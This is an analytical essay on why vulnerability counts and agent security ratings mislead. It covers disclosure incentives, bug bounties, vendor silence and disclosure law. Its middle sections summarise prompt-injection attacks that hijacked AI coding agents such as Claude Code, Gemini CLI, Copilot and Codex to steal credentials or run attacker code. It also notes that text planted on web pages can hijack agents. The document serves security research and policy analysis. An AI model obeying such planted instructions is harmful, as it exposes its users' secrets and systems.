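Most AI agents are new, and Adversa AI's report recommends rating them again every quarter. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) says this is because categories with few CVEs are in a "pre-discovery phase", in which research hasn't yet found existing flaws. At the pace Clark and colleagues measured, a typical new product would have its first quarterly review before anyone disclosed a flaw in it, although AI tools have probably shortened the wait since. The term "pre-discovery"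 assumes that flaws exist, but an unexamined agent may have none, and Adversa AI has an interest in that assumption because it sells security testing.

### The same software, searched harder

One way to separate the effects of attention and software quality is to change how hard people search for flaws without changing the software. Something close to this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in their own and open-source code. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using the model.

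Before the launch, each of the 13 firms disclosed about 29 flaws a month. Access raised that by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month. The average firm went from crediting about 4 flaws a month to its own staff to crediting 32. The increase was largest for high-impact flaws. The firms' software can't have become twice as bad within a few months, so most of the increase must come from the search for flaws.

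The exact figure is less certain because Anthropic chose the firms, Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules, and a comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, which Mosk ended in May 2026, gives an increase of only about 40%. Disclosures also don't show how many flaws remain. But only a very large correction would make a vendor's flaw count a plausible measure of its code's quality. The program also affected counts at other firms, because outside researchers who had worked only on the 13 firms' code now reported about two and a half times as many flaws elsewhere.

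Better tools have also found flaws in software that experts had examined for years. Lbath and colleagues studied severe flaws at least ten years old in software such as Windows and the Linux kernel. Between July and October 2026, people reported them at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of 2025. Most of this increase followed the general rise in CVE records, and outside the kernel the age of the flaw is known for only 2% to 3% of records. Even so, a decade of slower searching evidently left many flaws for better tools to find. If an agent resisted last year's testers, its 0.12 may hold only for the methods they used.

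### What goes missing between a flaw and a count

The people who run vulnerability databases have long complained about this. Steve Christey of MITRE and Brian Martin of the Open Security Foundation, who maintained two of the best-known ones, object in particular to people using vulnerability totals to decide which of two competing products is more secure. Their paper *Buying Into the Bias* (2013) describes four ways the totals go wrong.

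Selection bias arises because researchers pick the products and types of flaw that suit them, and database maintainers monitor only some of the places where findings appear. Publication bias arises when researchers or maintainers decide what to release. Abstraction bias arises because databases count flaws differently. One may give ten flaws a single identifier, while another gives each flaw its own. Measurement bias covers mistakes in analyzing a flaw, such as overestimating its severity.

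A few people can distort counts of reported flaws. In August 2008, a single researcher with a crude but effective method caused a spike in reports of one type of flaw, large enough to stand out in ten years of data. From 2012, two researchers did much the same to the count for a single product. Another, who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, began keeping new ones private to give his business an advantage. On a chart, that would look like an improvement in industrial security. Christey and Martin don't estimate how large these biases are overall.

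Some flaws are public but still have no CVE record. Empirical Security counted 1,983 such cases on October 5, 2026. The CVE Program calls them "Reserved but Public", and MITRE's *RBP Reporting* page attributes them to delays by the organizations that assign the identifiers. In the blog post *The Rundown*, Jericho (2021) says they are more likely when MITRE assigns an identifier directly to a researcher, who may publish the flaw and forget to tell MITRE.

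That gap is fairly small next to the almost 90,000 CVE records published from January to October. Other flaws never enter the CVE system. Jericho (2026), in *Shadow, Ghost, and Phantasmawhatever Vulnerabilities*, calls them "non-CVE" vulnerabilities and remarks that some people find it hard to believe they exist. A flaw can easily end up in this group if the vendor fixes it without publishing an advisory.

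The backlog of unpublished findings may be even larger. Mosk cites Anthropic's statement that its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them. His own estimates imply only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms.

AIRQ leaves out the least-studied agents, because Adversa AI rates an agent only if people use it and there is enough public evidence to grade most of its attack surface. This is better than giving those agents a falsely good score, provided that buyers don't take a missing profile as a sign of safety. But findings about the 100 rated agents, such as that 98 have the lethal trifecta, therefore describe agents that had already attracted some attention. Adversa AI warns that an obscure agent in a thinly covered class can shift the class average, so its ranking of the classes isn't reliable.

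### How recorded flaws are spread across AI products

Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025, of which 2,130, or 35%, came in 2025. That was 34.6% more than in 2024, while CVEs of all kinds rose by 17.9%. Trend Micro takes this as a sign of growing interest from attackers, but it could just as well reflect more AI products, more researchers studying them or worse code.

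More popular products seem to have more known vulnerabilities, although the evidence is limited. Anders (2026), in *AI Agent Vulnerability Report*, describes a scan of more than 204,000 agents by the company Nerq. Only 2.3% had known CVEs, and the most-used agents were more likely to have them. Anders says this is because popular agents get more scrutiny and "not because they're less secure", but doesn't test this. Popular agents probably also have more features and code, and therefore more places for flaws.

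OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own machine, is the extreme case. It became the most-starred project on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks of its launch, and IBM reports that the project has published more than 255 security advisories. AISLE, a company with an AI system for finding flaws, says it found 15 of the first 73 in a couple of weeks, more than any other researcher or group. Without AISLE, OpenClaw's count at the time might have been a fifth lower, even though the code would have been the same.

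But IBM also points out that OpenClaw has the lethal trifecta, so researchers may well have found so many flaws both because many of them looked and because the system is unsafe. The count doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

Open code might also make a system's record longer, since anyone can inspect it. In Clark and colleagues' data, it didn't speed up the first discovery, which took a median of 115 days for open-source releases and 98 for closed ones. That was before AI systems could read an entire codebase, so it may no longer hold. Open projects also tend to leave more public records of their flaws. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) found 226 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for 84 packages built around language models, an average of 2.7 each. A closed agent that its vendor runs and repairs on its own servers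 could have just as many flaws and no advisories.

Some types of flaw may also be reported less than others. When Shifat and colleagues classified 100 of the advisories by hand, only 18 involved prompt injection, the most common attack on AI agents, while 44 involved weaknesses in plugins, dependencies and other outside components. They found no new kind of coding error specific to language models. AI products may mostly fail in familiar ways. It may also be that the advisory system was built for coding errors and mostly receives reports of those, in which case an agent that is well coded but easy to manipulate would look safer than it is. Both explanations are probably partly true.

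None of these sources separates the effect of attention from the effect of real weakness on the number of flaws found, and no published study of AI products seems to have done so. That would require measuring how many hours or how much money people spent searching each agent, as well as counting the flaws they found. Shifat and colleagues acknowledge that they could analyze only disclosed flaws. For now, claims that an agent has many CVEs because it is popular, or because it is badly designed, are guesses, even when plausible.

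### Attackers pay attention too

There is still a good case for using the record, because attackers also prefer popular systems, so a count that partly measures popularity may partly measure danger. Before Project Glasswing began, attackers exploited 1.8% of the 13 firms' recorded flaws within two months of publication, compared with 0.9% for other non-Chinese firms. Mosk considers this consistent with attackers concentrating on widely used products. Defenders may also notice attacks on popular products more easily, which could explain some of the difference but probably not all of it.

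The later results show the limits of this argument. Disclosures at the 13 firms rose sharply, but the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to large non-Chinese firms. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers were already exploiting on the day of disclosure fell by about 60% relative to those firms and by about 70% relative to Chinese firms. Popularity attracts both researchers and attackers, so the record may be a rough guide to danger when one product is far better known than another. But a count that rises because the vendor has started searching harder is closer to good news.

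How likely an attack is and how easily it would succeed are separate questions, and a buyer needs answers to both. Suppose a well-known agent has withstood ten weeks of testing, while nobody has tested an obscure one. Suppose also that attackers are ten times as likely to target the well-known agent, and that anyone who attacks either agent will find a flaw if it has one.

| | Well-known agent | Obscure agent |
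|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone attacks it this year | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that it has a flaw | 12% | 50% |
| Chance of a break-in this year | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Chance of a break-in if an attacker has singled out the company | 12% | 50% |

The obscure agent is the safer choice for a company whose only worry is criminals looking for common targets, even though it is much more likely to have a flaw. But for a newspaper or a defense contractor with a determined enemy, it is about four times as dangerous as the alternative.

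Industrial equipment shows the same split. Hellsten and colleagues believe its EPSS scores are low because attacking it isn't profitable. If so, the scores don't show how hard the equipment is to break into. Among 113 flaws in their reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network, the median EPSS score was 0.03. Extending the forecast from 30 days to a year raised the median to 0.35, on the naive assumption that each score stays constant. The lack of profit didn't deter the attackers who hit the real network in 2015 and cut off power to as many as 225,000 customers.

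Obscurity may also be protecting AI agents less than it used to. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page doesn't have to choose a product, because the text reaches any agent that reads the page. In the example, the two agents become equally risky once the obscure one's chance of being attacked reaches 4.8%, less than a quarter of the well-known agent's.

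## How do vendors respond when published exploits cost them points?

If a score counts published exploits, a vendor can improve it by shipping an agent with fewer flaws or by letting fewer of its flaws become public. Vendors have a reason to improve their scores because buyers may use them to choose products. Adversa AI's *Attack Surface × Blast Radius × Defense Controls* suggests that companies use AIRQ to compare agents before buying, and that vendors use it to see how they rank against competitors.

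The scoring rules described earlier reward different behavior:

| What the score counts | Does repairing a flaw help? | Does keeping a flaw unpublished help? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of CVEs | No | Yes |
| Entries in KEV | No, because entries normally stay | Yes, because KEV requires a CVE |
| AIRQ's evidence penalties | The rules give no discount for it | Yes |
| AIVSS | Yes, because no flaw remains to score | Yes, if the assessor never hears of it |
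| The rater's own attacks, as in Snyk's tests | Yes, if the repair stops those attacks | No |
| Capabilities alone, as in ACRS | No | No |

Under the first three rules, a vendor gets the best score by fixing flaws quietly. That is much better for users than leaving the flaws unfixed, and it can be reasonable to delay an announcement until people have had time to update. But people who stay on an old version remain exposed, and without a public notice they have no particular reason to update.

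### Three bounties and no advisory

In October 2025, the security engineer Aonan Guan reported to Anthropic that an outsider could hijack Claude Code Security Review, an agent that checks proposed code changes for flaws. The agent works within GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on software projects, often with access to passwords and keys. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reported that Anthropic asked whether the attack could steal such credentials, and Guan showed that it could. In November, the company raised the attack's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid Guan $100. It also added a warning to the tool's documentation that it was "not hardened against prompt injection attacks".

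Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then stole credentials in similar ways through Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Google paid a $1,337 bounty. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, at first called the problem a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, but paid $500 in March 2026. By mid-April none of the three vendors had assigned a CVE or published an advisory, a notice telling users which versions are flawed and what to do. Guan told Lyons that some users were definitely still on a vulnerable version. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out that vulnerability scanners won't flag a flaw that has no CVE.

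The repairs were also limited. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Google added protective instructions to its agent's prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged, and Anthropic removed one tool. Guan believed the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle, although he hadn't tried a full bypass. If he is right, AIRQ's policy of giving no credit for repairs looks more sensible here than it did for Cursor, whose vendor had fixed all eight recorded vulnerabilities.

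None of the three vendors answered Lyons's questions, so their reasons are unknown. AIRQ can't have been one, because Adversa AI didn't launch it until June 4, 2026, and nobody has shown that any other rating influenced them. The reasons may be more ordinary. GitHub classified its problem as a known architectural limitation, and Anthropic may have thought the warning in its documentation was enough. CVE rules are also poorly suited to prompt injection, as described earlier.

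### What the vendors published before Black Hat

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the security company Novee demonstrated related attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Novee attacked the agents in the vendors' own code repositories, where they ran with default settings. The vendors had responded in different ways:

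| Agent | What the attack achieved | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Ran the attacker's code and stole credentials | Several patches, and a CVE published on June 23 and rated 6.0 |
| Google's Gemini CLI | Stole credentials, and could have led to tampering with software that others install | An advisory on April 24 and a CVE on June 24, both rated 10.0 |
| OpenAI's Codex | Planted instructions that persisted through several stages of an automated job | Changes to OpenAI's own repository and a warning in its documentation |

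Google assigned a CVE to the Gemini CLI flaw six weeks before the talk and credited a Novee researcher, according to the official record, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), though Underhill names only the CVE for Claude Code. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) shows that Google had published its advisory two months before it assigned the CVE. During those two months, a count of CVEs would have missed a flaw that Google had publicly given the maximum severity score.

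Anthropic also published before the talk. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates its entry June 17, and OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates the CVE June 23. Underhill mentions no CVE for OpenAI, possibly because OpenAI saw the problem as an unsafe setup of its own repository rather than a flaw in Codex. Novee warned that other organizations with similar setups could still be vulnerable.

The CVE records also cover less than the advisories and demonstrations. The Claude Code record describes a way to leak data without the user's permission, which explains its moderate score of 6.0, but Novee's attack also ran code. Google's advisory covers two weaknesses in Gemini CLI: how it decides which folders to trust and how it limits the commands it runs. The CVE record describes only the first.

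Google issued its advisory nine days after Lyons's article, so bad publicity may have had an effect. But the advisory credits researchers from Novee and another company, Pillar Security, and doesn't mention Guan. Google also had to warn customers that the repair changed default settings and could stop their automated jobs from working. Its repair for Guan's attack required nothing from most users, so it was easier to make quietly.

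A flaw can still enter the record when the vendor says nothing. On June 5, Microsoft (2026) reported finding that Anthropic's Claude Code could expose secrets in GitHub Actions. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub had issued no advisory about Guan's attack on Copilot a few months earlier. Companies may well be more willing to publicize a competitor's flaws than their own, and a vendor that expects this has less to gain from keeping quiet.

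### When a CVE costs more than silence

AIRQ's penalties make it possible to work out when a vendor would lose points by filing a CVE. The following is an inference from the Adversa AI rules and not evidence about what any vendor was thinking. The table shows the adjusted grade for one factor with a base grade of 3, assuming that raters apply only the largest penalty:

| What other people have published | Vendor files no CVE | Vendor files a CVE scored below 7.0 | Vendor files a CVE scored 7.0 or more |
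|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| A demonstrated attack that needs an action by the user | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| A demonstrated attack that needs no action by the user | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Filing a CVE loses a vendor the most points when nobody else knows about the flaw, which is also when the public most depends on the vendor to report it. Once someone demonstrates an attack that needs no action by the user, filing a CVE loses the vendor no more points. According to SecurityWeek, Guan's attacks on the Anthropic and Google agents needed no user action, while the Copilot attack required someone to assign the agent a task. If AIRQ had existed at the time, Anthropic and Google would have benefited from staying silent only until Guan published, while GitHub could have continued to benefit afterward.

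Vendors often score their own flaws, and a score below 7.0 saves them half a point, so the rules also reward them for underrating those flaws. There is no sign that Anthropic did this with its 6.0, which matches a record that describes only a data leak. A rater could reduce the temptation by checking the vendor's score before choosing a penalty.

As in the earlier examples, a CVE has little effect on AIRQ's headline score. For the unstudied agent with a defense score of 5, a CVE with the +2.0 penalty on external data would lower the score only from 5.06 to 5.03.

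An advisory could improve that agent's headline score. Suppose raters had given one of its controls 1 point because they could only infer that it existed, and the advisory described the control well enough to earn 2. The headline score would rise to 5.51 despite the penalty. But the vendor could earn the same point by describing the control in ordinary documentation without disclosing the flaw, so AIRQ gives vendors more reason to document their defenses than to report their failures.

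### What vendors agree to hear about

Before a vendor can decide whether to publish a flaw, someone has to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. It found no public way to report a flaw at 96 of them, or 36%. Another 40% ran bug bounty programs, which pay for valid reports. The rest accepted reports but did not pay for them, and some of these provided only an email address.

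Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among those that did, acceptance depended heavily on how they described the problem:

| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its outputs | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
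| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies usually accepted problems defined by a familiar security failure, such as one customer seeing another's data, but were more likely to exclude problems defined by the model's output. Google explained in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Other companies excluded behavior that they considered normal for a language model, that had no measurable security impact, or that couldn't be reproduced consistently.

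Some of these exclusions are reasonable, since a bounty program can't pay for every false statement a chatbot makes. But exclusions also affect ratings, because a researcher who finds an excluded problem may have no formal way to report it. A rater then sees an empty record whether the vendor's model resists jailbreaks well or the vendor doesn't accept reports about them.

A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports of AI vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues point out that Cursor's policy didn't mention them, yet Cursor had patched a prompt injection flaw and published an advisory about it. They couldn't see the rules of private bounty programs, and their data end in August 2025.

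A policy of welcoming vulnerability reports doesn't guarantee that the flaws are published either. Piao and colleagues put Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the nine most active supporters of AI vulnerability reports, yet their users never received an advisory about the flaws Guan reported. Microsoft was involved through GitHub, which has a separate policy. A rating that gave credit for a bounty program alone would have rewarded all three companies for accepting his reports.

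### Evidence that publicity helps

The strongest argument for counting published exploits is that publicity makes vendors act. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues compared how quickly vendors patched ordinary software flaws before and after the flaws became public. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if disclosure raised a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch from 2% to 5%, the median wait would fall from about 34 days to about 14.

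That is a large effect, but it may not carry over fully to AI agents. A patch can remove an ordinary coding error completely, but a vendor under pressure to respond to prompt injection may release a repair that stops only the published attack. The study also measured how fast vendors repaired known flaws, not whether they wrote safer software afterward.

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, Telang and Wattal (2007) found that a vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a flaw in its products. The loss was greater for severe flaws, for small vendors, in competitive markets, and when no patch was ready.

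This gives vendors a reason to write safer software, but also to keep flaws secret. The finding about patches is more useful for designing a score. Investors seem to penalize a vendor less if it has already repaired the flaw, while AIRQ's penalty is the same either way. A smaller penalty for repaired flaws would bring AIRQ closer to how investors treat vendors.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

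Requiring vendors to publish every flaw they know about, in order to reduce secrecy, might backfire. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) explain in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that a company has to disclose only what it knows, so a strict duty to disclose can make it less willing to look for flaws.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that buyers would pay $100 for an agent they knew was safe and $40 for one they knew was unsafe, and that half of all agents are safe. If vendors must publish their test results, an untested agent sells for the average, $70. A vendor that tests has an equal chance of getting $100 or $40, which also averages $70, so on average it loses what it spent on the test.

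Now suppose that disclosure is voluntary and half of the vendors test. Those with good results publish them and charge $100. Those with bad results keep quiet, and buyers can't tell them apart from vendors that never tested. Out of every 100 agents, 75 have no published result. Of these, 25 are safe and 50 are unsafe, so buyers will pay $60 for one. A vendor that tests averages $80 per sale, while one that doesn't gets $60, so testing is worthwhile if it costs less than $20 per sale.

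Polinsky and Shavell conclude that mandatory disclosure is better for buyers if companies' knowledge of product risks stays the same, but that companies will learn more about those risks when disclosure is voluntary. Either rule can therefore be better overall. The two rules have the same effect if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, regardless of fault, because they then bear the cost whether or not they disclose the risk.

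The example leaves out repairs, which are a major reason to test software, since a vendor that finds a flaw can often fix it and sell a better product. A vendor is also less protected by not knowing about a flaw when outsiders can find it, as Guan, Novee and Microsoft did. Project Glasswing suggests that these reasons to test can outweigh the benefit of not knowing. The firms in it searched their own code and disclosed many more flaws, although they had yet to publish most of their early findings, perhaps because repairs take time.

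Scores could discourage testing in much the same way if they penalized vendors for flaws the vendors found and reported themselves. A vendor that expected outsiders to overlook its agent would then do best not to test it too closely.

### Credit for advisories and quick repairs

Raters could reduce this problem by adding fewer points for flaws that vendors disclose themselves. For example, a rater might add only 0.5 points for a flaw that the vendor found, repaired and described in an advisory, and remove those points after a year if no similar flaw appeared. The rater would add the full 2.0 points if an outsider had to publish the flaw because the vendor didn't.

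A discount for flaws that vendors report themselves would make the score somewhat less accurate as an estimate of the remaining flaws. Flaws that turn up quickly are a sign that more remain, and the discount would ignore part of that evidence. The trade is probably still a good one, because vendors will stop reporting flaws if doing so always counts against them. A rater could avoid some of the loss of accuracy by showing two figures, one for the estimated risk and one for how the vendor handles flaws.

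The credit for disclosing and repairing a flaw should never exceed the penalty for having it. Otherwise a vendor could improve its score by publishing many trivial advisories, or by leaving small flaws in place to announce later. A rater would also have to check that repairs work. Anthropic and Google would have earned easy credit for quick repairs to Guan's attacks if nobody had asked whether a slightly different attack would succeed.

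Raters could also look for vendors that stay quiet by checking whether each vendor issued an advisory for the attacks that outsiders have published, and how long it took. This check would have caught the three vendors in April 2026, but it can't detect flaws that only the vendor knows about.

### What the law requires

Legal duties to report incidents can make silence riskier for vendors, but few would have covered these cases. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. These include the theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A coding agent that leaks a customer's password would not normally qualify. The law also exempts these reports from public records requests, so a rater usually couldn't use them as evidence about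 a particular product.

From September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products to the authorities. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, more details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. They must also inform affected users. The duty applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used the flaw, so a researcher's demonstration like Guan's or Novee's doesn't trigger it. That condition may give manufacturers a reason not to look hard for signs of attacks.

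Broader duties begin on December 11, 2027, when manufacturers will have to publish information about vulnerabilities once they have released a security update. They can delay if publishing immediately would be too dangerous. The rule would cover flaws that vendors fix quietly, even if no attacker had used them, but only if the AI agent counts as a product under the law. Some purely online services probably won't qualify.

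The same law will require manufacturers to test their products' security regularly and to have a policy for handling reports from outsiders, which many of the companies in Piao and colleagues' sample lacked. The testing requirement partly answers Polinsky and Shavell's objection, since a manufacturer couldn't lawfully avoid discovering flaws by refusing to test. It could still choose tests that were unlikely to find much.

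## How do scores change what researchers study and publish?

The public record also depends on outside researchers, who choose which products to attack. A researcher who finds a flaw may get a payment from the vendor, credit in a CVE record, and publicity that leads to paid work. But the search takes time and may find nothing, and access to the product can cost money. The vendor might also mistake the test for a real attack and close the researcher's account or sue.

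Suppose a researcher has two free weeks to look for a serious flaw in one of two AI agents. The first is well known, and its bounty program would pay $10,000 for such a flaw. The researcher estimates a 30% chance of finding one. The second is obscure and less carefully built, so the chance is 60%, but its vendor pays nothing and has never said whether outsiders may test it. The expected payment is $3,000 for the first and zero for the second. Most researchers would choose the first, even though they are half as likely to find a flaw in it.

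Open code attracts researchers for similar reasons. Researchers can read it without asking anyone and attack a copy on their own machine, so they have no account to lose and face less legal risk.

AIRQ is too new to have influenced most of the research described here. But any rating that counts published attacks will reflect the choices researchers have already made to earn money, gain publicity and avoid lawsuits.

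### Fifteen attacks in fifteen days

In August 2025, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger began publishing one report a day on flaws in AI products. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) summarized the first 15, which covered ten products, including ChatGPT, Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Some of the attacks leaked private data, and others ran commands the attacker chose. Rehberger must have done much of the work earlier, because many of the vendors had already had 90 or 120 days to fix the flaws. Willison found that many still hadn't, mostly where a fix would have made the tool much less useful.

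If someone had rated these products by their published attacks on July 31 and again on August 15, all ten would have rated worse the second time, including those whose vendors had just fixed the flaws. A similar product that Rehberger hadn't written about would have risen in the ranking without having changed.

A simple count of reports would also depend on how Rehberger divided up the material. The coding agents Devin and Google's Jules each got three reports and Cursor got one, but that doesn't make Devin and Jules three times as dangerous as Cursor. AIRQ avoids most of this problem because its penalties depend on the strength of the evidence, not the number of reports. A rater who looked only at CVEs might have missed most of the series, since Willison gives CVE numbers for only two of the 15 attacks, though others may have had one.

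The series did make the record more accurate. Rehberger spent $500 testing Devin and found that it had no protection against planted text that made it run commands. If nobody had published an attack on Devin before, its clean record would have been badly misleading.

### What bounties pay for

Bounties don't follow severity closely, as Guan's $100 for a flaw rated 9.4 suggests. One reason is that vendors also pay according to which product has the flaw. Google's main bounty program sorts products into tiers by how much damage a flaw in them could do. Reviewers rate the severity of the attack separately, so two equally severe flaws can earn very different amounts. Google's bounty program for AI products also has tiers. SecurityWeek reports that Search and the Gemini apps are in the top tier and Jules is in the middle tier.

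Rewards also depend on the type of finding. In November 2026, OpenAI more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium, high and critical security flaws, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). In March, OpenAI launched a separate program for problems, such as prompt injection, that may not count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). That program excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs a private one for jailbreaks that defeat its biology safeguards (OpenAI, 2026).

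| Finding | Maximum payment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A complete chain of exploits against Google's Chrome browser | $250,000 before bonuses | SecurityWeek |
| An exceptional critical flaw in an OpenAI product | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Pogorelec |
| A universal jailbreak of OpenAI's biology safeguards | $50,000 | OpenAI |
| Other critical flaws in OpenAI's core products | $30,000 before bonuses | Pogorelec |
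| A severe problem under OpenAI's March program | $7,500 at launch | SecurityWeek |

The March program accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time. This saves reviewers from investigating flukes, but less reliable attacks can still be dangerous. If planted text hijacks an agent 30% of the time and ten agents read it independently, there is a 97% chance that it hijacks at least one. Researchers who find such attacks have less reason to report them, so the record will probably contain too few of them.

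### Do bigger rewards produce better reports?

Bigger rewards seem to change what researchers look for. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum payment for flaws in top-tier products from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. Wang, Banchio and their colleagues all worked at Google, so they had access to its private data. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), they compared the flaws that outsiders reported in the 18 months before the change with those reported in the six months after.

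The total number of flaws rose by about 37%, but statistical tests didn't establish that the higher rewards caused the increase. The evidence was stronger for the most valuable reports. Top-tier flaws rose by three a month, and reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Two other Google programs that hadn't raised their rewards had no significant increase.

The average payment for a flaw of high or critical severity more than tripled, but the number found rose by only 55%, from 9.9 to 15.3 a month. Researchers seem to have responded more by moving to the most important products and writing better reports than by searching harder for severe flaws in general.

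The number of newcomers didn't rise either, but a small group of very productive researchers joined. Wang and colleagues suggest that some may have come from other companies' programs, since no other large program raised its rewards at the time. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) found a similar effect across 35 programs on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties. When a new program launched, reports to existing ones fell, and they fell more when the new program offered larger rewards.

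A product's record can therefore improve just because a competitor has started paying more. Raters could allow for this by recording when each vendor opened its bounty and how much it paid. Bounties can also direct researchers to neglected code. OpenAI's new rules offer extra money for testing newly launched features, which would help with the quiet period after a release.

### Too many reports to read

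Rewards also attract people who haven't found anything. curl, open-source software that transfers data in billions of devices, began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019. The project confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000. For years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as people sent AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that payments would stop on January 31.

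Reports fell sharply at first, according to *curl security moves again* (2026), though curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying for reports. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them were confirmed, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). That implies at least six times as many real vulnerabilities a month as in 2025.

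Ending the payments may not be what fixed the problem, because AI tools were improving at the same time and almost every report now used them. Money alone also can't explain the flood of reports at curl, since other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase.

Good reports also became a problem because there were so many of them. In *The pressure*, Stenberg wrote that curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that he spent almost all his days on them. The project expected to publish at least 60 CVEs in 2026, a record, but it hadn't had a high-severity one since October 2023. As at the Project Glasswing firms, most of the rise probably came from harder searching rather than worse code.

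Other programs have cut back. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, reported that Google had suspended its open-source bug bounty until 2027 because "the vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions weren't valid. Apple now limits how many reports each researcher can have open, and researchers who reach the limit reportedly wait 30 days to file again (Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*). According to SecurityWeek, the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, has stopped taking new reports.

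Google encouraged researchers to try its other bounty programs instead, so some researchers will probably move from its open-source code to its commercial products. If researchers report fewer flaws in Google's open-source projects in the coming months, the pause may be the reason.

False reports could also affect ratings directly. AIRQ adds 0.5 points for an attack that someone has described but not demonstrated, and AI tools can now produce convincing descriptions of flaws that don't exist. If these claims were wrong as often as reports to curl were in 2025, at least 19 in 20 would be wrong. Raters should probably add nothing until someone confirms the flaw.

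More searching also makes it riskier for researchers to wait before publishing. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of secret vulnerabilities each year. But the curl project now gets detailed duplicate reports, so a researcher who gives a vendor the usual 90 days to fix a flaw may be more likely to lose the credit to someone else. Attackers could also find the flaw in that time.

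### When a finding can't change the score

A score based on capability alone, such as ACRS, doesn't include published attacks. A vendor therefore can't improve its score by paying for tests, and a researcher can't draw attention to a flaw by showing that it changed the score. If many buyers relied on such scores, vendors might spend less on testing.

This effect is predicted from incentives and has not been measured, and it may be small. Vendors paid bounties long before anyone rated AI agents, and they have other reasons to want to know about flaws in their products. If they cut their bounties, professional researchers would probably leave first. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who come across flaws while using a product respond little to higher pay.

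Capability scores could improve testing if someone used them to decide which tests to fund. A large company could pay for tests of the most powerful agents it uses, including obscure ones that researchers would otherwise ignore. To measure the overall effect, researchers could compare how many flaws people report in similar agents before and after large buyers adopt a capability score.

### Permission to test

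A legal safe harbor would make it less risky for researchers to test products without the vendor's invitation. In the simplest version, a vendor promises not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they act in good faith. Good faith might require researchers to use their own test accounts, stop once they have shown that a flaw exists, and give the vendor time to fix it.

A vendor can make this promise only for its own systems, but AI agents often use other companies' email and file services. OpenAI requires tests of such connections to follow the other companies' terms, so a researcher could have OpenAI's permission and still get into trouble with one of those companies. A law could protect researchers more fully. It would also cover vendors that never make such a promise, and their products may most need outside testing.

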